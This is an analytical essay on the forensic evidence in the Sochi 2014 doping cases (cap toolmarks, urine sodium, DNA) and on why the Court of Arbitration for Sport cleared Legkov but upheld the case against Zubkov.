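The figure of 8 is a lower limit, and the true ratio could be much higher. A run of 24 bottles without a false alarm would be likely whether the ratio were 1,000 or far more, so it is too short to distinguish these cases. Adding the 22 test bottles, none of which had multiple T marks after normal closing, would raise the lower limit to about 16, but the team had used those bottles to decide what counted as a T mark. To establish a ratio of 1,000 by counting alone, the team would have needed nearly 3,000 normally closed bottles without a false alarm. At 8 to 12 hours each, that would have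 taken at least about 24,000 hours.

The rest of the figure is expert judgement. Champod acknowledged that, after only 22 bottles, he could not rule out that normal use could produce multiple T marks. He based the ratio on the nature and shape of the marks and how well they fitted metal tools working at several points. His reasoning is plausible, because normal closing always moves the same parts in the same way, and he found the T marks in positions "alien to" those that regular closing produces. If he is right about the mechanics, the ratio is well above 8. But "more than 1,000" reflects his confidence in that argument rather than an experimental measurement.

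There is some reason for care with this evidence, because reports and commentators have criticised the scientific foundation of toolmark analysis, as Patteet and Champod acknowledge in a later paper. Their paper deals with whether a particular tool made a particular mark, which is difficult to determine because one tool can leave quite different scratches each time. Lausanne only had to decide whether somebody had used any tool of this general kind, which is easier. Champod admitted that he had "no idea" which tools the people at Sochi had used.

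All 36 bottles with multiple T marks came from protected athletes, which is further evidence that does not depend on the figure of 1,000. If multiple marks occurred at random, some should have turned up in the bottles of unprotected athletes. If four in five of the 232 bottles came from protected athletes, the probability that all 36 would be theirs by chance is about 1 in 3,000, and it is lower still if the share was smaller. This assumes that the examiners did not know whose bottles they were looking at. Even then, the result rules out only chance, and something else that happened to the protected athletes' bottles could still explain the marks.

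### The objections and Champod's replies

The athletes called three experts of their own. Geoffrey Arnold, a consultant forensic scientist, based his critique on Champod's reports and had no access to the team's notes or the questioned bottles. Alexey Bushin and Evgeniya Burova came from the Russian Federal Centre of Forensic Science. The IOC relied on an audit by the Swedish National Forensic Centre, which had inspected the laboratory. The auditors concluded that the method met scientific and forensic requirements and that its conservative approach avoided overstating the findings.

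Arnold mainly objected that Champod had compared tampering only with normal use, when an innocent cause other than normal use might produce the same marks. Arnold found that a finger could easily dislodge the metal ring from a cap, and that moving the ring or the spring left marks that looked compatible with those on the questioned bottles. A piece of grit caught under the cap could also scratch it. Bushin and Burova added that a T mark proves only that some object had been in the gap.

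Champod replied that the IOC had asked him to weigh two propositions, not to test every alternative. He had seen no sign of contamination in any of the blind bottles. He said finger marks would not appear in the same way as T marks or have all their attributes.

Arnold is right that if a third explanation predicts the marks equally well, a ratio of 1,000 between the first two doesn't help decide between tampering and the third. But grit and fidgeting fingers are poor explanations, because they would have to have affected 36 bottles from protected athletes without leaving multiple T marks in any of the 24 blind ones.

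Arnold also argued that many other sources could produce the marks, because the British expert and the Lausanne team had produced similar ones with different tools. This argument is less persuasive, because different prying tools ought to leave similar marks if prying up the ring causes them, and neither experiment involved an innocent cause.

**Loosely closed and empty test bottles.** All three experts objected that Champod had forced open only bottles closed to 11 clicks or fewer, although his first proposition assumed that the athlete had followed the regular instructions. The Russian experts took those instructions to mean 14 or 15 clicks. Arnold suspected bias because the team had chosen looser caps after finding that tighter ones produced too many marks.

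Champod answered that his test bottles still counted as sealed under the manufacturer's instructions. He said that tighter caps would show more marks of the same kind, and that he had therefore chosen the bottles on which tampering was hardest to detect. The Swedish auditors agreed that 6 to 11 clicks gave good conditions for tampering. Based on what they learned during the audit, they also reported that the Lausanne method could not open bottles closed to 14 or 15 clicks without seriously damaging the cap or the tools.

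Champod's choice was sound for detecting tampering, but it leaves a gap in the case that anyone opened the Sochi bottles. If an athlete had tightened the cap fully, the Lausanne method could not have opened the bottle and reused it. Champod said that his team had opened three or four bottles at 15 clicks in early trials, using different tools, so tight bottles were not impossible to open, but his main experiments did not show that it could be done cleanly.

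The test bottles were also empty, whereas those from Sochi had held urine and spent years in a freezer. Champod said that urine, oxidation and long freezing had no visible effect on the marks. The blind bottles from the Games support his claim for bottles closed normally, but they do not show what happens when someone forces open a full bottle.

Arnold called the data "clearly too limited", and Burova made the same criticism. Champod replied that each cap has 12 faces, so the 11 forced and 10 normally closed bottles had yielded 252 faces to examine, and the bottles opened later another 120. Counting faces overstates the sample size, because the 12 faces of a cap share one closing, one opening and one operator, and so cannot count as 12 separate tests.

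Most members of the team had no casework experience, and some were students with 15 days of training. Everyone had an equal vote in the meetings that settled disagreements, so Arnold worried that novices could outvote experts. Champod said that all had at least a bachelor's or master's degree in forensic science and that at least three examiners discussed each classification. The Swedish auditors considered the short training appropriate for an urgent, narrow task. The results on the blind bottles are better evidence of the examiners' skill than their qualifications are, because the bottles tested how the examiners performed, but there were only 24 of them.

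Arnold and the Russian experts objected that examiners had to place every mark in one of the three classes, with no category for doubtful marks. The Swedish audit confirmed that U and T marks are difficult to tell apart, and that the team classed as T any mark it could not recognise. The auditors considered this a safeguard, because such a mark could lead to a neutral conclusion about the bottle.

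That works when there are only one or two unexplained marks. Several in the same cap might count as multiple T marks, which would turn uncertainty into very strong evidence of tampering. Burova complained that the report did not specify its criteria for classifying marks. Clear criteria, including when isolated marks become multiple ones, would have let outsiders judge how often unexplained marks could be counted as strong evidence.

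The British expert who first examined one bottle recorded seven sets of marks, but Champod's team later found more than 40 T marks, as well as F and U marks on all 12 faces. Arnold inferred that most of the T marks had appeared after the British examination. If so, someone damaged the evidence while investigators held it.

The possibility that handling in London caused the marks deserves more attention than the theories about grit and fingers. It could explain why the marks were confined to protected athletes, since all 96 Olympic bottles that the British expert examined came from them. However, the two counts are not directly comparable, because a set can contain several marks and the Lausanne team spent a working day or more examining every face of each cap. One would also expect handling in London to have marked most of the 96 bottles, but at most 36 had marks. Photographs of the inside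 of every cap, taken before the bottles left storage in Lausanne, would have settled the question.

### Had the athletes left the caps loose?

Champod's team also tried to work out how tightly the athletes had closed the tampered bottles. Some T marks ran at an angle, and from their position the team could estimate the height of the glass shoulder when someone inserted the tools. That height shows how far down the cap was. By November 2017 the team could make this estimate for 15 of the 25 bottles with multiple T marks. The estimates were 12 clicks or fewer for all 15 bottles, and fewer than 10 for most.

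The 24 blind bottles were much tighter. Two were at 13 clicks, twelve at 14 and ten at 15. The 127 questioned bottles were also tight when they reached Lausanne, with none below 12 clicks and most at 14 or 15. If the estimates are correct, whoever resealed the tampered bottles screwed the caps down further than the athletes had.

The IOC argued that some athletes had deliberately left their caps loose to make the FSB's work easier. The blind bottles give this some support. None of the 24 had a loose cap, so loose caps were probably uncommon, and the FSB could hardly have relied on finding one by luck whenever it needed to open a particular athlete's bottle. The theory would also explain how the swappers avoided the difficulties Lausanne had with tight caps.

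But the inference compares two different measurements. The team measured the cap height directly on the blind bottles, while on the tampered ones it had to reconstruct an earlier height from scratches, assuming that tools had made them. Bushin and Burova said that the reconstruction had been roughly right for only 5 of 21 bottles, even under ideal conditions. Random errors would have scattered the estimates, so some of the 15 should have come out above 12 clicks. But a method that consistently read too low could have produced the whole difference. If the 21 bottles were the ones Champod's team had forced open, all of them had been closed to 11 clicks or fewer. The method would then never have been tried on a tight bottle, which would have made such a fault hard to detect.

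The 15 bottles may also be a biased sample. If the FSB's tools had the same limits as Lausanne's, the team could have returned only loosely closed bottles with their caps intact, and the bottles it failed to open would not be among the 15. There is no estimate for the other 10 bottles with multiple T marks. Champod suggested that the absence of angled marks might reflect a different way of working with the tools or a more skilful operator.

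The Russian officials who ran the doping control stations rejected the idea that caps were left loose on purpose. Maxim Verevkin told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that this was "simply unfeasible" with international observers present. His evidence and that of Andrey Knyazev conflict with Champod's estimates, unless the officers who checked the caps missed the difference or were part of the scheme. An officer who checked only whether the cap was locked and watertight could have missed the difference, since a loose cap can be both.

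In the cases before the arbitrators, the athlete's intention mattered as well as the position of the cap. An athlete who stopped turning the cap at 10 clicks out of habit would have left the FSB the same gap as one told to stop there.

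## What did salt and DNA in the stored urine show?

Investigators also tested the urine for added salt and for DNA from anyone other than the athlete, because the marks inside the caps could not show whether anyone had changed the contents of the bottles.

### Why a swapper would add salt

Michel Burnier, head of kidney medicine at the University Hospital in Lausanne, carried out the salt study for the IOC. He told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that an athlete who collects clean urine away from competition is usually well hydrated, so the urine's specific gravity is probably between 1.015 and 1.020. The same athlete is likely to produce denser urine straight after a race, so the clean urine may need added salt to match the specific gravity on the doping control form.

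When the body is short of water, the kidneys produce urine that is more concentrated in many substances at once. Adding table salt also raises the density, but it adds only sodium and chloride. The density then matches the figure on the form, but the urine contains too much sodium and chloride relative to its other substances. Burnier thought that the swappers "probably intended to match only the specific gravity" and never considered that someone might later measure the sodium.

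The best substance to compare with sodium is creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A person excretes a fairly steady amount of it each day, so its concentration in urine depends largely on how much water the urine contains. If the density rises sharply and the creatinine does not, the cause is probably something other than a shortage of water.

In a later case before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the IOC also cited four emails of 8 May 2015 between Rodchenkov and Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who had run the Sochi laboratory's reception section. According to the IOC, the emails explain how the team adjusted the urine's density.

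### Comparing Sochi with Vancouver

Burnier's reference group was 250 samples from athletes of many countries at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. He compared them with 250 samples from Russian athletes at Sochi, without knowing whose they were. He gave sodium in millimoles per litre (mmol/l), a unit based on the number of particles rather than their weight.

He treated a sample as an outlier if its sodium concentration was more than three standard deviations above the Vancouver mean. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. For men, the cut-off was 95.4 + (3 × 49.37), or about 243 mmol/l.

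| Sodium, mmol/l | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver mean (standard deviation) | 95.4 (49.4) | 67.4 (40.9) |
| Highest Vancouver value | 250 | 180 |
| Cut-off for an outlier | 243 | 190 |
| Sochi mean (standard deviation) | 135.0 (111.5) | 126.7 (132.0) |
| Highest Sochi value | 843 | 719 |
| Sochi samples above the cut-off | 5 | 8 |

All five of the men's outliers came from bobsledders. Of the women's, four came from ice hockey players, three from skiers and one from a biathlete. Burnier said it "defies" probability that extreme values would cluster in so few groups by chance. Sample swapping could explain the clustering, but teammates may also share habits that affect these values, so the pattern is stronger evidence against chance than against other innocent explanations.

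The three-standard-deviation cut-off is only a screening tool. One man at Vancouver exceeded it, with 250 mmol/l, yet Burnier considered every Vancouver value physiologically plausible. If about one in 250 ordinary urine samples exceeds the cut-off, one of the 13 Sochi outliers could easily be untampered. The IOC later told the court that the 13 samples showed a more than 99 per cent probability of manipulation. The cut-off cannot establish that probability, because it shows only that such values are rare in ordinary urine.

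The highest values are much harder to explain. One bobsledder's sample contained 845 mmol/l of sodium. A mole of sodium chloride weighs 58.44 grams, so if all the sodium came from table salt, the sample contained:

0.845 × 58.44 = 49.4 grams of salt per litre

Burnier's own figure was 49.7 grams. A man who passed one litre of such urine in a day would excrete about 50 grams of salt. Burnier cited reports that people in parts of Russia and Central Asia, where salt consumption is very high, eat 15 to 20 grams a day.

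The creatinine level makes the figure even less plausible. The sample contained 7,666 micromoles of creatinine per litre, and Burnier expected a male athlete to excrete about 20,000 micromoles a day. At this concentration, the bobsledder would have had to pass 2.6 litres of urine a day, containing about 130 grams of salt. Burnier later told the court that he meant the calculation only to show how absurd the result was, and all the experts agreed that nobody can work out a person's daily salt intake from a single sample.

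All 13 outliers also had abnormally high chloride, but their potassium and calcium were not raised in the same way. Burnier said that when high sodium comes from eating a lot, potassium and calcium often rise too. The pattern in the outliers suggested that someone had added table salt to the bottles.

### The same athlete a few days apart

After his first report, Burnier received other measurements for ten of the athletes with high salt, which let him compare most of them with themselves. This is a better test than comparing them with strangers, because it removes lasting differences in diet and muscle mass. Four of the athletes show the main patterns:

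| Athlete and test dates | Sodium, mmol/l | Specific gravity | Creatinine, micromoles per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobsledder, 12 and 17 February | 62, then 845 | 1.010, then 1.028 | 6,078, then 7,666 |
| Skier, 6 and 17 February | 37, then 484 | 1.010, then 1.017 | Fell by half |
| Second bobsledder, 15 and 23 February | 66, then 485 | 1.015, then 1.023 | 11,682, then 7,778 |
| Ice hockey player, 9 and 15 February | 494, then 585 | Very high both times | Raised both times |

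The specific gravity of the first bobsledder's urine rose from 1.010 to 1.028 in five days. Pure water has a specific gravity of 1.000, so the excess over water rose 2.8-fold. Dehydration should have raised his creatinine by roughly the same factor, to about 17,000, but it rose by only a quarter. His potassium was much the same in both samples, while his sodium rose nearly 14-fold. Added salt explains all these figures, whereas dehydration explains only the density.

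The contradiction is sharper for the skier and the second bobsledder, because their creatinine fell as their urine became denser. The hockey player's samples show no such contradiction. The suspicion against her is based on the amount of sodium, unless someone manipulated both samples, as Burnier believed.

Burnier considered manipulation less likely for another bobsledder. His two samples differed much less from each other, and his high value was the closest to normal of those Burnier compared.

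### What the athletes' expert accepted and disputed

The athletes called David Charytan, a kidney specialist at Harvard Medical School, as an expert witness. He mainly objected that sodium in urine has no normal range. The amount changes with diet, blood pressure and water loss, so a rare value may be a healthy response to unusual conditions. He thought sodium values should be judged against what the body can produce rather than what is common among athletes.

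That is a better question than whether a sample crosses a statistical cut-off, but Charytan's answer supports much of the case against the samples. He accepted values between 300 and 400 mmol/l as possible, found anything above 450 "difficult to explain physiologically", and put values above 600 outside the range of natural urine. At least seven of the 13 outliers were above 450. His argument therefore helps the athletes with the lowest outliers much more than it helps the bobsledder with 845.

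Charytan also disputed Burnier's claim that the outliers came from urine that was not very concentrated. Most had a specific gravity above 1.020 and many were above 1.025, which Charytan called very concentrated. But Burnier was judging concentration by creatinine. Added salt would produce high density with modest creatinine, so density alone cannot show whether the urine was naturally concentrated.

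Charytan questioned Vancouver as a standard of comparison because the median sodium at Sochi was 20 to 30 per cent higher, a difference that a few extreme samples could hardly produce. Diet may explain part of the gap. Burnier said that Russians eat one or two grams more salt a day than other Europeans. The Sochi urine was also denser, with an average specific gravity of 1.019 against 1.013 at Vancouver, but its average potassium was slightly lower, which would not be expected if the urine had merely contained less water. Differences in diet could account for this, as could small additions of salt to bottles below the cut-off, and the averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

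Charytan also objected that Burnier had been inconsistent. Burnier found the extremely high potassium in three Vancouver samples unusual and could not explain it well, yet he did not call those samples manipulated. Charytan was right that an unexplained extreme value is not by itself evidence of fraud. But there was more evidence that the Sochi samples had been manipulated, including sodium levels that both men thought the body could not produce.

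The laboratory's instrument could measure sodium only up to 350 mmol/l, so technicians diluted stronger samples with distilled water and multiplied the result. Charytan warned that this would also multiply any error from a careless dilution. He cited one reading of about 800 whose paired sample gave about 500, a difference of roughly 38 per cent. Burnier answered that the laboratory was certified, handled each sample separately and had checked its dilutions. Reducing the reading of 845 by 38 per cent would still leave about 524, which is above the level that Charytan found hard to explain.

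Charytan said that someone planning such a scheme could easily have improved on salt, for instance by using potassium or urea, which urine also contains. He may be right, but the swappers had to pass a density check, and salt was enough for that. If nobody was looking for the trace it left, they may have seen no reason to use anything else.

Charytan also wrote that Burnier's calculations could not distinguish deliberate manipulation from contamination or laboratory error. The Court of Arbitration for Sport addressed this in *CAS 2017/A/5422 Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*. Zubkov won two bobsleigh gold medals at Sochi, and his sample from 23 February contained 847 mmol/l of sodium. Both experts agreed that no natural cause could produce so much, and Zubkov offered no theory of accidental contamination.

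The arbitrators inferred from the added salt that Zubkov's urine had been swapped. They reasoned that nobody would benefit from salting the urine he had given at the control station, because the salt would have made it denser than the form recorded without hiding any drug. Adding salt made sense only if the bottle held replacement urine that was not dense enough to match the form. This finding was central to the decision against him.

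### Did the salty bottles have marked caps?

The salt results also provide a check on the toolmarks, because neither could have caused the other. According to the IOC's submission in the later case, 11 of the 13 bottles with abnormal sodium had marks clear enough to support a conclusion about their opening.

If the IOC meant multiple T marks, the overlap between marks and excess salt is striking. Champod's team found such marks in 36 of the 232 bottles, so if salt and marks were unrelated, about two of the 13 salty bottles should have had them. Rough handling in London might have scratched some caps, but it would not explain why the marks were concentrated in bottles with too much salt. The overlap makes it considerably more likely that whoever made the marks had opened the bottles.

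If 11 of the 36 marked bottles were salt outliers, the other 25 had sodium below the cut-off, which means that many swaps would not have needed much salt.

### A borderline sample

Olga Zaytseva was the biathlete among the 13 outliers. Her sample of 19 February had 347 mmol/l of sodium, compared with roughly 150 and 200 in her two earlier ones. Burnier and Charytan argued about this value again before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, this time with Irina Bobkova, a professor at Sechenov University in Moscow whose report supported Zaytseva. All three agreed that the human body can produce such a value.

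Charytan cited a Chinese study with a reading of 345 mmol/l and a Japanese study of 887 people in which the highest reading was 307. Burnier replied that the Japanese volunteers were aged 40 to 75, only one had reached 307, and the average was around 100. In his own studies, healthy young people on a very salty diet had reached 250. Someone who averaged 200 would vary by about 50 from day to day. Charytan said the level in hospital patients could change by 90 to 100 within hours.

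They also disagreed about how a race affects the salt in urine. Burnier said that salt lost in sweat leaves less to excrete in urine, so sweating could not explain the result. Charytan pointed out that an athlete whose sweat is mostly water may at first produce saltier urine, until she has lost enough salt for her kidneys to start retaining it.

Zaytseva's lawyers argued that she was not an outlier among Russian athletes. Burnier had written that all 13 samples were also more than two standard deviations above the Sochi mean, but his published figures for women put that threshold at 391 mmol/l, well above her 347. He explained that the suspicious samples had inflated the standard deviation. Without them it fell to about 70, which makes her sample an outlier. Removing suspected samples before testing them is somewhat circular, but leaving them in can hide outliers.

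Burnier said that her creatinine matched the density in all three of her samples, and that water loss therefore could not explain the extra sodium in the last one. But if someone had added much salt to raise the density, her creatinine should have been too low for the new reading, as it was for the first bobsledder. A small addition might be undetectable within the normal variation. The match therefore makes the sodium look odd but does not clearly support a swap.

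The sodium result alone is weak evidence against her. Other evidence included multiple T marks in the caps of this bottle and one of her earlier ones. According to LawInSport, the court found in 2020 that she had committed urine substitution.

### Male DNA in two women's samples

The IOC also asked Vincent Castella, head of forensic genetics at Lausanne's University Centre of Legal Medicine, to test a few Russian samples for DNA. Standard tests found some male DNA in the urine of two women ice hockey players. Castella then examined the Y chromosome, which men normally have and women do not. One sample contained DNA from at least three men, and the other apparently from one man. At least two independent analyses confirmed the results.

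Castella told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that one sample had 20 times as much female DNA as male, and the other 40 times as much. He tried to convert these ratios into volumes of urine. Because women's urine contains about six times as much DNA as men's, on his figures, the calculation for the first sample is:

6 × female volume ÷ male volume = 20

The female volume is then about 3.3 times the male volume, or 77 millilitres to 23 in every 100. Castella estimated roughly 70 to 30. For the second sample, the formula gives 87 to 13, and he estimated 85 to 15. If he was right, both samples contained substantial amounts of added male urine rather than stray traces.

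Susan Pope, a British forensic scientist who testified for the athletes, accepted that the samples contained more than one person's DNA. But she said that little research supported the six-to-one ratio and that the number of cells people shed in urine varies greatly. If women's urine had only twice as much DNA as men's, the first sample would be about 9 per cent male urine instead of 23.

Her more basic objection was that a DNA test does not show which body fluid the DNA came from. If some of it came from saliva, semen or skin, the volume calculation is meaningless. She described the amounts of male DNA as very small and similar to those she had seen in samples contaminated in forensic laboratories.

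Contamination could have happened at several points. Doping control uses clean containers, but even a sterile container can contain stray DNA, which does not affect a drug test. Someone talking over an open cup can drop saliva into it, and an athlete can carry another person's DNA on her hands. Pope also recalled the "Phantom of Heilbronn", a supposed criminal whose DNA turned up at many crime scenes in Germany. The DNA belonged to someone involved in making the investigators' swabs.

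Castella thought contamination was unlikely, but did not rule it out. Contamination in a factory would probably come from one person, whereas these two samples contained DNA from four men. He had also found the male DNA in only 4 millilitres of urine, and thought brief contact with the collection vessel would not have left enough to detect. He called deliberate mixing a "realistic" explanation.

Both experts agreed that recent sex could leave a man's DNA in a woman's urine. Castella's laboratory had not tested for semen because nobody had asked it to. A later case suggests that this explanation was worth checking. Zaytseva told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that McLaren's expert had found a mixture of female DNA that did not include hers in a sample she gave in October 2014. According to her submission, the IOC's expert then found her DNA and a man's, and further analysis identified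 the man as her husband. The couple had been trying for a child.

Sex with a partner could explain the hockey sample that contained one man's DNA, but it is a less likely explanation for the sample that contained DNA from at least three men. But putting men's urine in a woman's bottle would have defeated the purpose of the urine bank. A shortage of clean urine might explain why someone would do so, since Rodchenkov doubted that the bank held any for the hockey team.

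The DNA is therefore suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than the highest salt readings. The athletes' own expert could offer no natural cause for sodium at 845 mmol/l, while both experts accepted that the male DNA could have an innocent cause. Tests for semen, DNA profiles from the staff who handled the samples, and the same Y-chromosome test on women nobody suspected would have helped show how likely an innocent cause was.

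### When DNA can catch a substitution

DNA is much more useful for detecting substitution when someone else provides all the urine. In September 2019, WADA began Operation Arrow to investigate weightlifters suspected of this. Sport Resolutions' *WADA weightlifting doping investigation reveals “doppelgangers” impersonating athletes to provide clean samples* describes it as a covert investigation of substitution at the point of collection, before the bottle is sealed.

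According to WADA, by October 2020 the investigators had used DNA profiles to identify 18 weightlifters from six countries who were suspected of urine substitution. They also found that lookalikes had impersonated athletes at the tests. Sky Sports (2020) reported that DNA had confirmed substitution by 10 athletes, so 18 is the number of suspects, not proven cases. WADA passed the cases to the International Testing Agency, which runs weightlifting's anti-doping programme, and planned to share the method with other sports.

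A lookalike can provide urine in the athlete's place, even in front of an honest officer, with the bottle intact and the chain of custody in order. Neither the cap nor the salt would show the fraud, but the DNA would not match a sample known to come from the athlete.

### What tests of the contents cannot see

The swapping method at Sochi was designed to use the athlete's own urine, so a DNA match is expected whether or not anyone swapped the sample. The IOC argued in several cases that the absence of foreign DNA was consistent with a successful swap. In Legkov's case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport replied that it was equally consistent with his denial. The likelihood ratio, as used for the bottle caps, is about 1, so the result should not change anyone's opinion. In Zubkov's sample, for example, all the DNA was his, although the salt convinced the arbitrators that somebody had replaced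 the urine.

Salt can reveal a swap only if the clean urine was less dense than the form recorded and salt was added to make up the difference. Urine that already matched the form needed no salt, and the arbitrators said that diluting urine that was too dense would leave no obvious chemical trace. McLaren's experts had reported a few samples with too little sodium to be natural, but Burnier would not draw conclusions from low values. A dehydrated person's kidneys retain sodium, so an untouched sample can contain very little.

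Judging roughly from the Lausanne results, a normal salt reading helps an athlete's case only a little. If someone swapped the urine in all 36 bottles with multiple T marks, and 25 of those bottles had normal sodium, then about 70 per cent of swapped samples would give a normal reading, as would almost all untouched ones. If the other evidence suggested a 50 per cent chance of a swap, a normal reading would lower it only to about 41 per cent.

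## Why were some athletes cleared and others not?

Two Russian gold medallists went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport with almost the same evidence against them. The skier Alexander Legkov and the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov were both on the Duchess List, and both had multiple T marks in the caps of two bottles. Rodchenkov said he had swapped both men's urine on 23 February 2014. Zubkov's sample from that day contained more salt than a human body can produce, whereas the salt level in Legkov's was normal. In February 2018 the court cleared Legkov and confirmed that Zubkov had broken the rules.

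They were among 39 athletes whose appeals the court decided on the same day. It upheld 28 appeals in full and 11 in part, leaving the violation in place but reducing the punishment in those 11 cases.

### The IOC's reasoning in 2017

The Oswald commission first satisfied itself that officials had swapped samples at Sochi, then concluded that the scheme "could not work without the personal implication of the athletes". The clean urine had to come from the athlete, and in the commission's view, an athlete who supplied it took part in the swap as much as the person who refilled the bottle. The commission also inferred drug use, because swapping a clean sample would have been pointless.

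The commission said it would judge each athlete separately, but it took the scheme into account in every case. *CAS 2017/A/5444 Olga Zaytseva v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2020 award on one of the biathletes, describes the commission's method. The commission compared the evidence to a puzzle and weighed each piece by how well it fitted the others. In Zaytseva's case, it drew a "decisive inference" from her name on the Duchess List alone. It barred her, Legkov and Zubkov from the Olympics for life.

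A bank of the athletes' own clean urine could hardly exist without any athlete's help, but this is weaker evidence that a particular athlete helped. Some bottles from athletes on the Duchess List had no T marks, so a name on the list does not prove that anyone swapped that athlete's urine.

The puzzle method can also become circular. A tribunal that already accepts the overall picture can fit almost any result into it, even the absence of foreign DNA.

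### What the court required

The arbitrators examined the facts afresh and held a six-day hearing, at which Rodchenkov, McLaren and others gave oral evidence that the commission had never heard. The IOC had to prove each violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", the usual standard in doping cases, which is higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The rules give no percentage, but the evidence must be more convincing when the charge is more serious.

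The IOC cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and a successful cover-up leaves little direct evidence. The panel was therefore willing to draw inferences if it was satisfied that the underlying facts were true. But it would not infer that a particular athlete had joined the scheme just because the scheme existed.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport also had to decide when an athlete is responsible for a swap that someone else carries out. An athlete is normally responsible for a banned substance in his body whether or not he knew of it. If the same rule applied to swapped urine, a stranger could make an athlete guilty by tampering with his bottle. The court therefore held an athlete responsible only if he had done something, or failed to do something, that helped the swap, and if he knew or should have known that a swap was likely.

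The IOC alleged three such acts: giving clean urine before the Games, leaving the caps loose, and sending pictures of the doping control forms. The panel said any one of them would be enough, because it was hard to imagine an innocent reason for doing it.

### Why Legkov won

The IOC could not say when or where Legkov had given clean urine. It had no eyewitness, container or message to show that he had. Rodchenkov testified that Irina Rodionova, the sports ministry official who collected the urine, had brought him many of Legkov's samples in the summer of 2013 to check whether they were fit for the "Sochi Plan". The panel gave this testimony little weight because nothing else supported it.

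There was no direct evidence about the forms either. The IOC argued that someone must have sent them because the scheme required it. The panel would not assume that Legkov was part of the scheme, since that was what the IOC had to prove.

Champod could estimate how far the cap had originally been closed on only one of Legkov's bottles. He accepted that a bottle closed to fewer than seven clicks might leak. Under the IOC's theory, Legkov would therefore have had to stop closing a bottle at roughly eight to 11 clicks while an officer watched. The panel thought this was a narrow range to hit, and it found no support for the IOC's suggestion that the officers might have been part of the plan.

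The Duchess List did not prove that Legkov had taken the cocktail. The IOC had also accused athletes who were not on the list, such as the women's ice hockey players. McLaren testified that Rodchenkov had told him "most" protected athletes were on doping programmes. This implies that some were not, and McLaren could not say which.

The remaining evidence was the T marks, and the arbitrators gave five reasons for not relying on them alone, all raised by the athletes' experts. Champod had not investigated other possible causes, such as transport. His team had mostly tested loosely closed bottles, and the bottles were empty. Its benchmark for normal wear came from only 11 bottles, and the team had no category for marks of uncertain origin.

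The panel considered the loose caps significant because forcing the cap at 12 clicks or more had left obvious scratches and once broken the bottle. It reasoned that if the athletes had closed their bottles fully, the caps should have had more marks than they did. This partly assumes that the athletes did close them fully, which was in dispute. If they had left the caps loose, as the IOC alleged, one would expect fewer marks. The panel's other four points are sound reasons to doubt that the marks were as conclusive as Champod thought, but they are not evidence that Legkov's bottles were untouched.

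Legkov also called witnesses who said he had spent most of the preceding months abroad with foreign coaches and passed many tests by foreign laboratories. The panel gave this limited weight because an athlete who was clean abroad in autumn could still take drugs elsewhere in February. It restored his gold medal and annulled the disqualification of the Russian relay team with which he had won silver.

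### Why Zubkov lost

The panel repeated its five doubts about the T marks in Zubkov's case, and again found no direct evidence that he had given clean urine, sent his forms or left his caps loose. The salt changed the outcome because it allowed the arbitrators to build a chain of inferences, set out in *CAS 2017/A/5422*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport award on his appeal:

1. The impossible salt showed that someone had replaced the urine.
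2. All the DNA was Zubkov's, so the replacement urine was his.
3. Nobody could have obtained it without his cooperation, so he had supplied it before the Games.
4. As an experienced competitor, he must have known that such a request was irregular and what it was for.
5. Swapping clean urine for clean urine is pointless, so he had also used a banned drug.

The DNA match alone could not show that the urine had been swapped. But once the salt had shown a swap, the match identified the source of the replacement urine, which pointed to the athlete's own part in the scheme.

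The third step is less certain than the first two. Rodchenkov said he had once replaced the urine of the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova with an older sample of hers that the laboratory already held. The Moscow laboratory also had a record of a hospital check-up Zaytseva had in October 2012, and nobody explained how it got there. An athlete's urine could therefore have reached the laboratory for an apparently innocent purpose. However, the panel saw no plausible way of obtaining Zubkov's urine without his knowledge, and he did not suggest one.

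The fifth step does not fit easily with the panel's treatment of Legkov. If officials swapped protected athletes' samples automatically, and some of those athletes were not on doping programmes, officials may have swapped some clean urine as a precaution. It is still hard to see why a clean athlete would stock a urine bank. The inference that Zubkov doped is therefore reasonable, but less certain than the finding that someone swapped his urine.

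Zubkov's appeal succeeded in part. The panel cleared him of the separate offence of tampering because urine substitution came under a more specific rule. It also cleared him of complicity, which means helping someone else to break the rules, because it had no evidence that he had done so. The IOC had relied on the case of three Austrian skiers at the 2006 Turin Games, who stayed in a house with their coaches and doctors and used banned saline infusions there. But those athletes had knowingly cooperated, and some had helped others with the infusions.

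The panel also reduced Zubkov's lifetime Olympic ban to a ban from one Games, PyeongChang 2018. The IOC had justified the life ban by the scale of the conspiracy, but the panel had not ruled on that. The arbitrators added that the IOC had suspended the Russian Olympic Committee for only one Winter Games, and that those who merely benefited from the alleged scheme should not be punished more harshly than its instigators. Zubkov still lost both his gold medals, and the crews he had piloted also lost their results.

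### Should the arbitrators have combined the evidence?

The panel said it would consider the evidence both individually and collectively. In Legkov's case, though, it mostly assessed the items one at a time, found each insufficient, and concluded that nothing had been proved.

Judging each finding separately can undervalue a case built on several moderately strong findings. Suppose that two independent findings are each five times more probable if someone tampered with a bottle than if nobody did. Starting from an even chance, either finding alone raises the probability of tampering to 83 per cent, and the two together raise it to 96 per cent. A tribunal that considers 83 per cent insufficient and judges each finding separately would discard both, without considering the 96 per cent probability they support together.

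For Legkov, the result depends mainly on how strongly the T marks indicate tampering. Suppose that the Duchess List and Rodchenkov's testimony gave a 50 per cent chance that someone had swapped the urine in one of the marked bottles. The lowest likelihood ratio that the blind bottles support, about 8, would raise that to about 85 per cent after allowing for the normal salt. Champod's ratio of 1,000 would raise it to 99.9 per cent. If the starting chance were 80 per cent, even the lower ratio would raise it to about 96 per cent.

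Combining the evidence therefore helps the IOC, but a court must still decide how far to trust Champod. An 85 per cent probability of guilt is also not obviously enough to end a career. If a court sanctioned 39 athletes on cases of that strength, it could expect about six to be innocent.

The same evidence could also be counted twice. The Duchess List is incriminating largely because Rodchenkov explained what it was for, so the list and his testimony are not independent. Two marked bottles from one athlete are not independent either, if the same rough handling could have scratched both.

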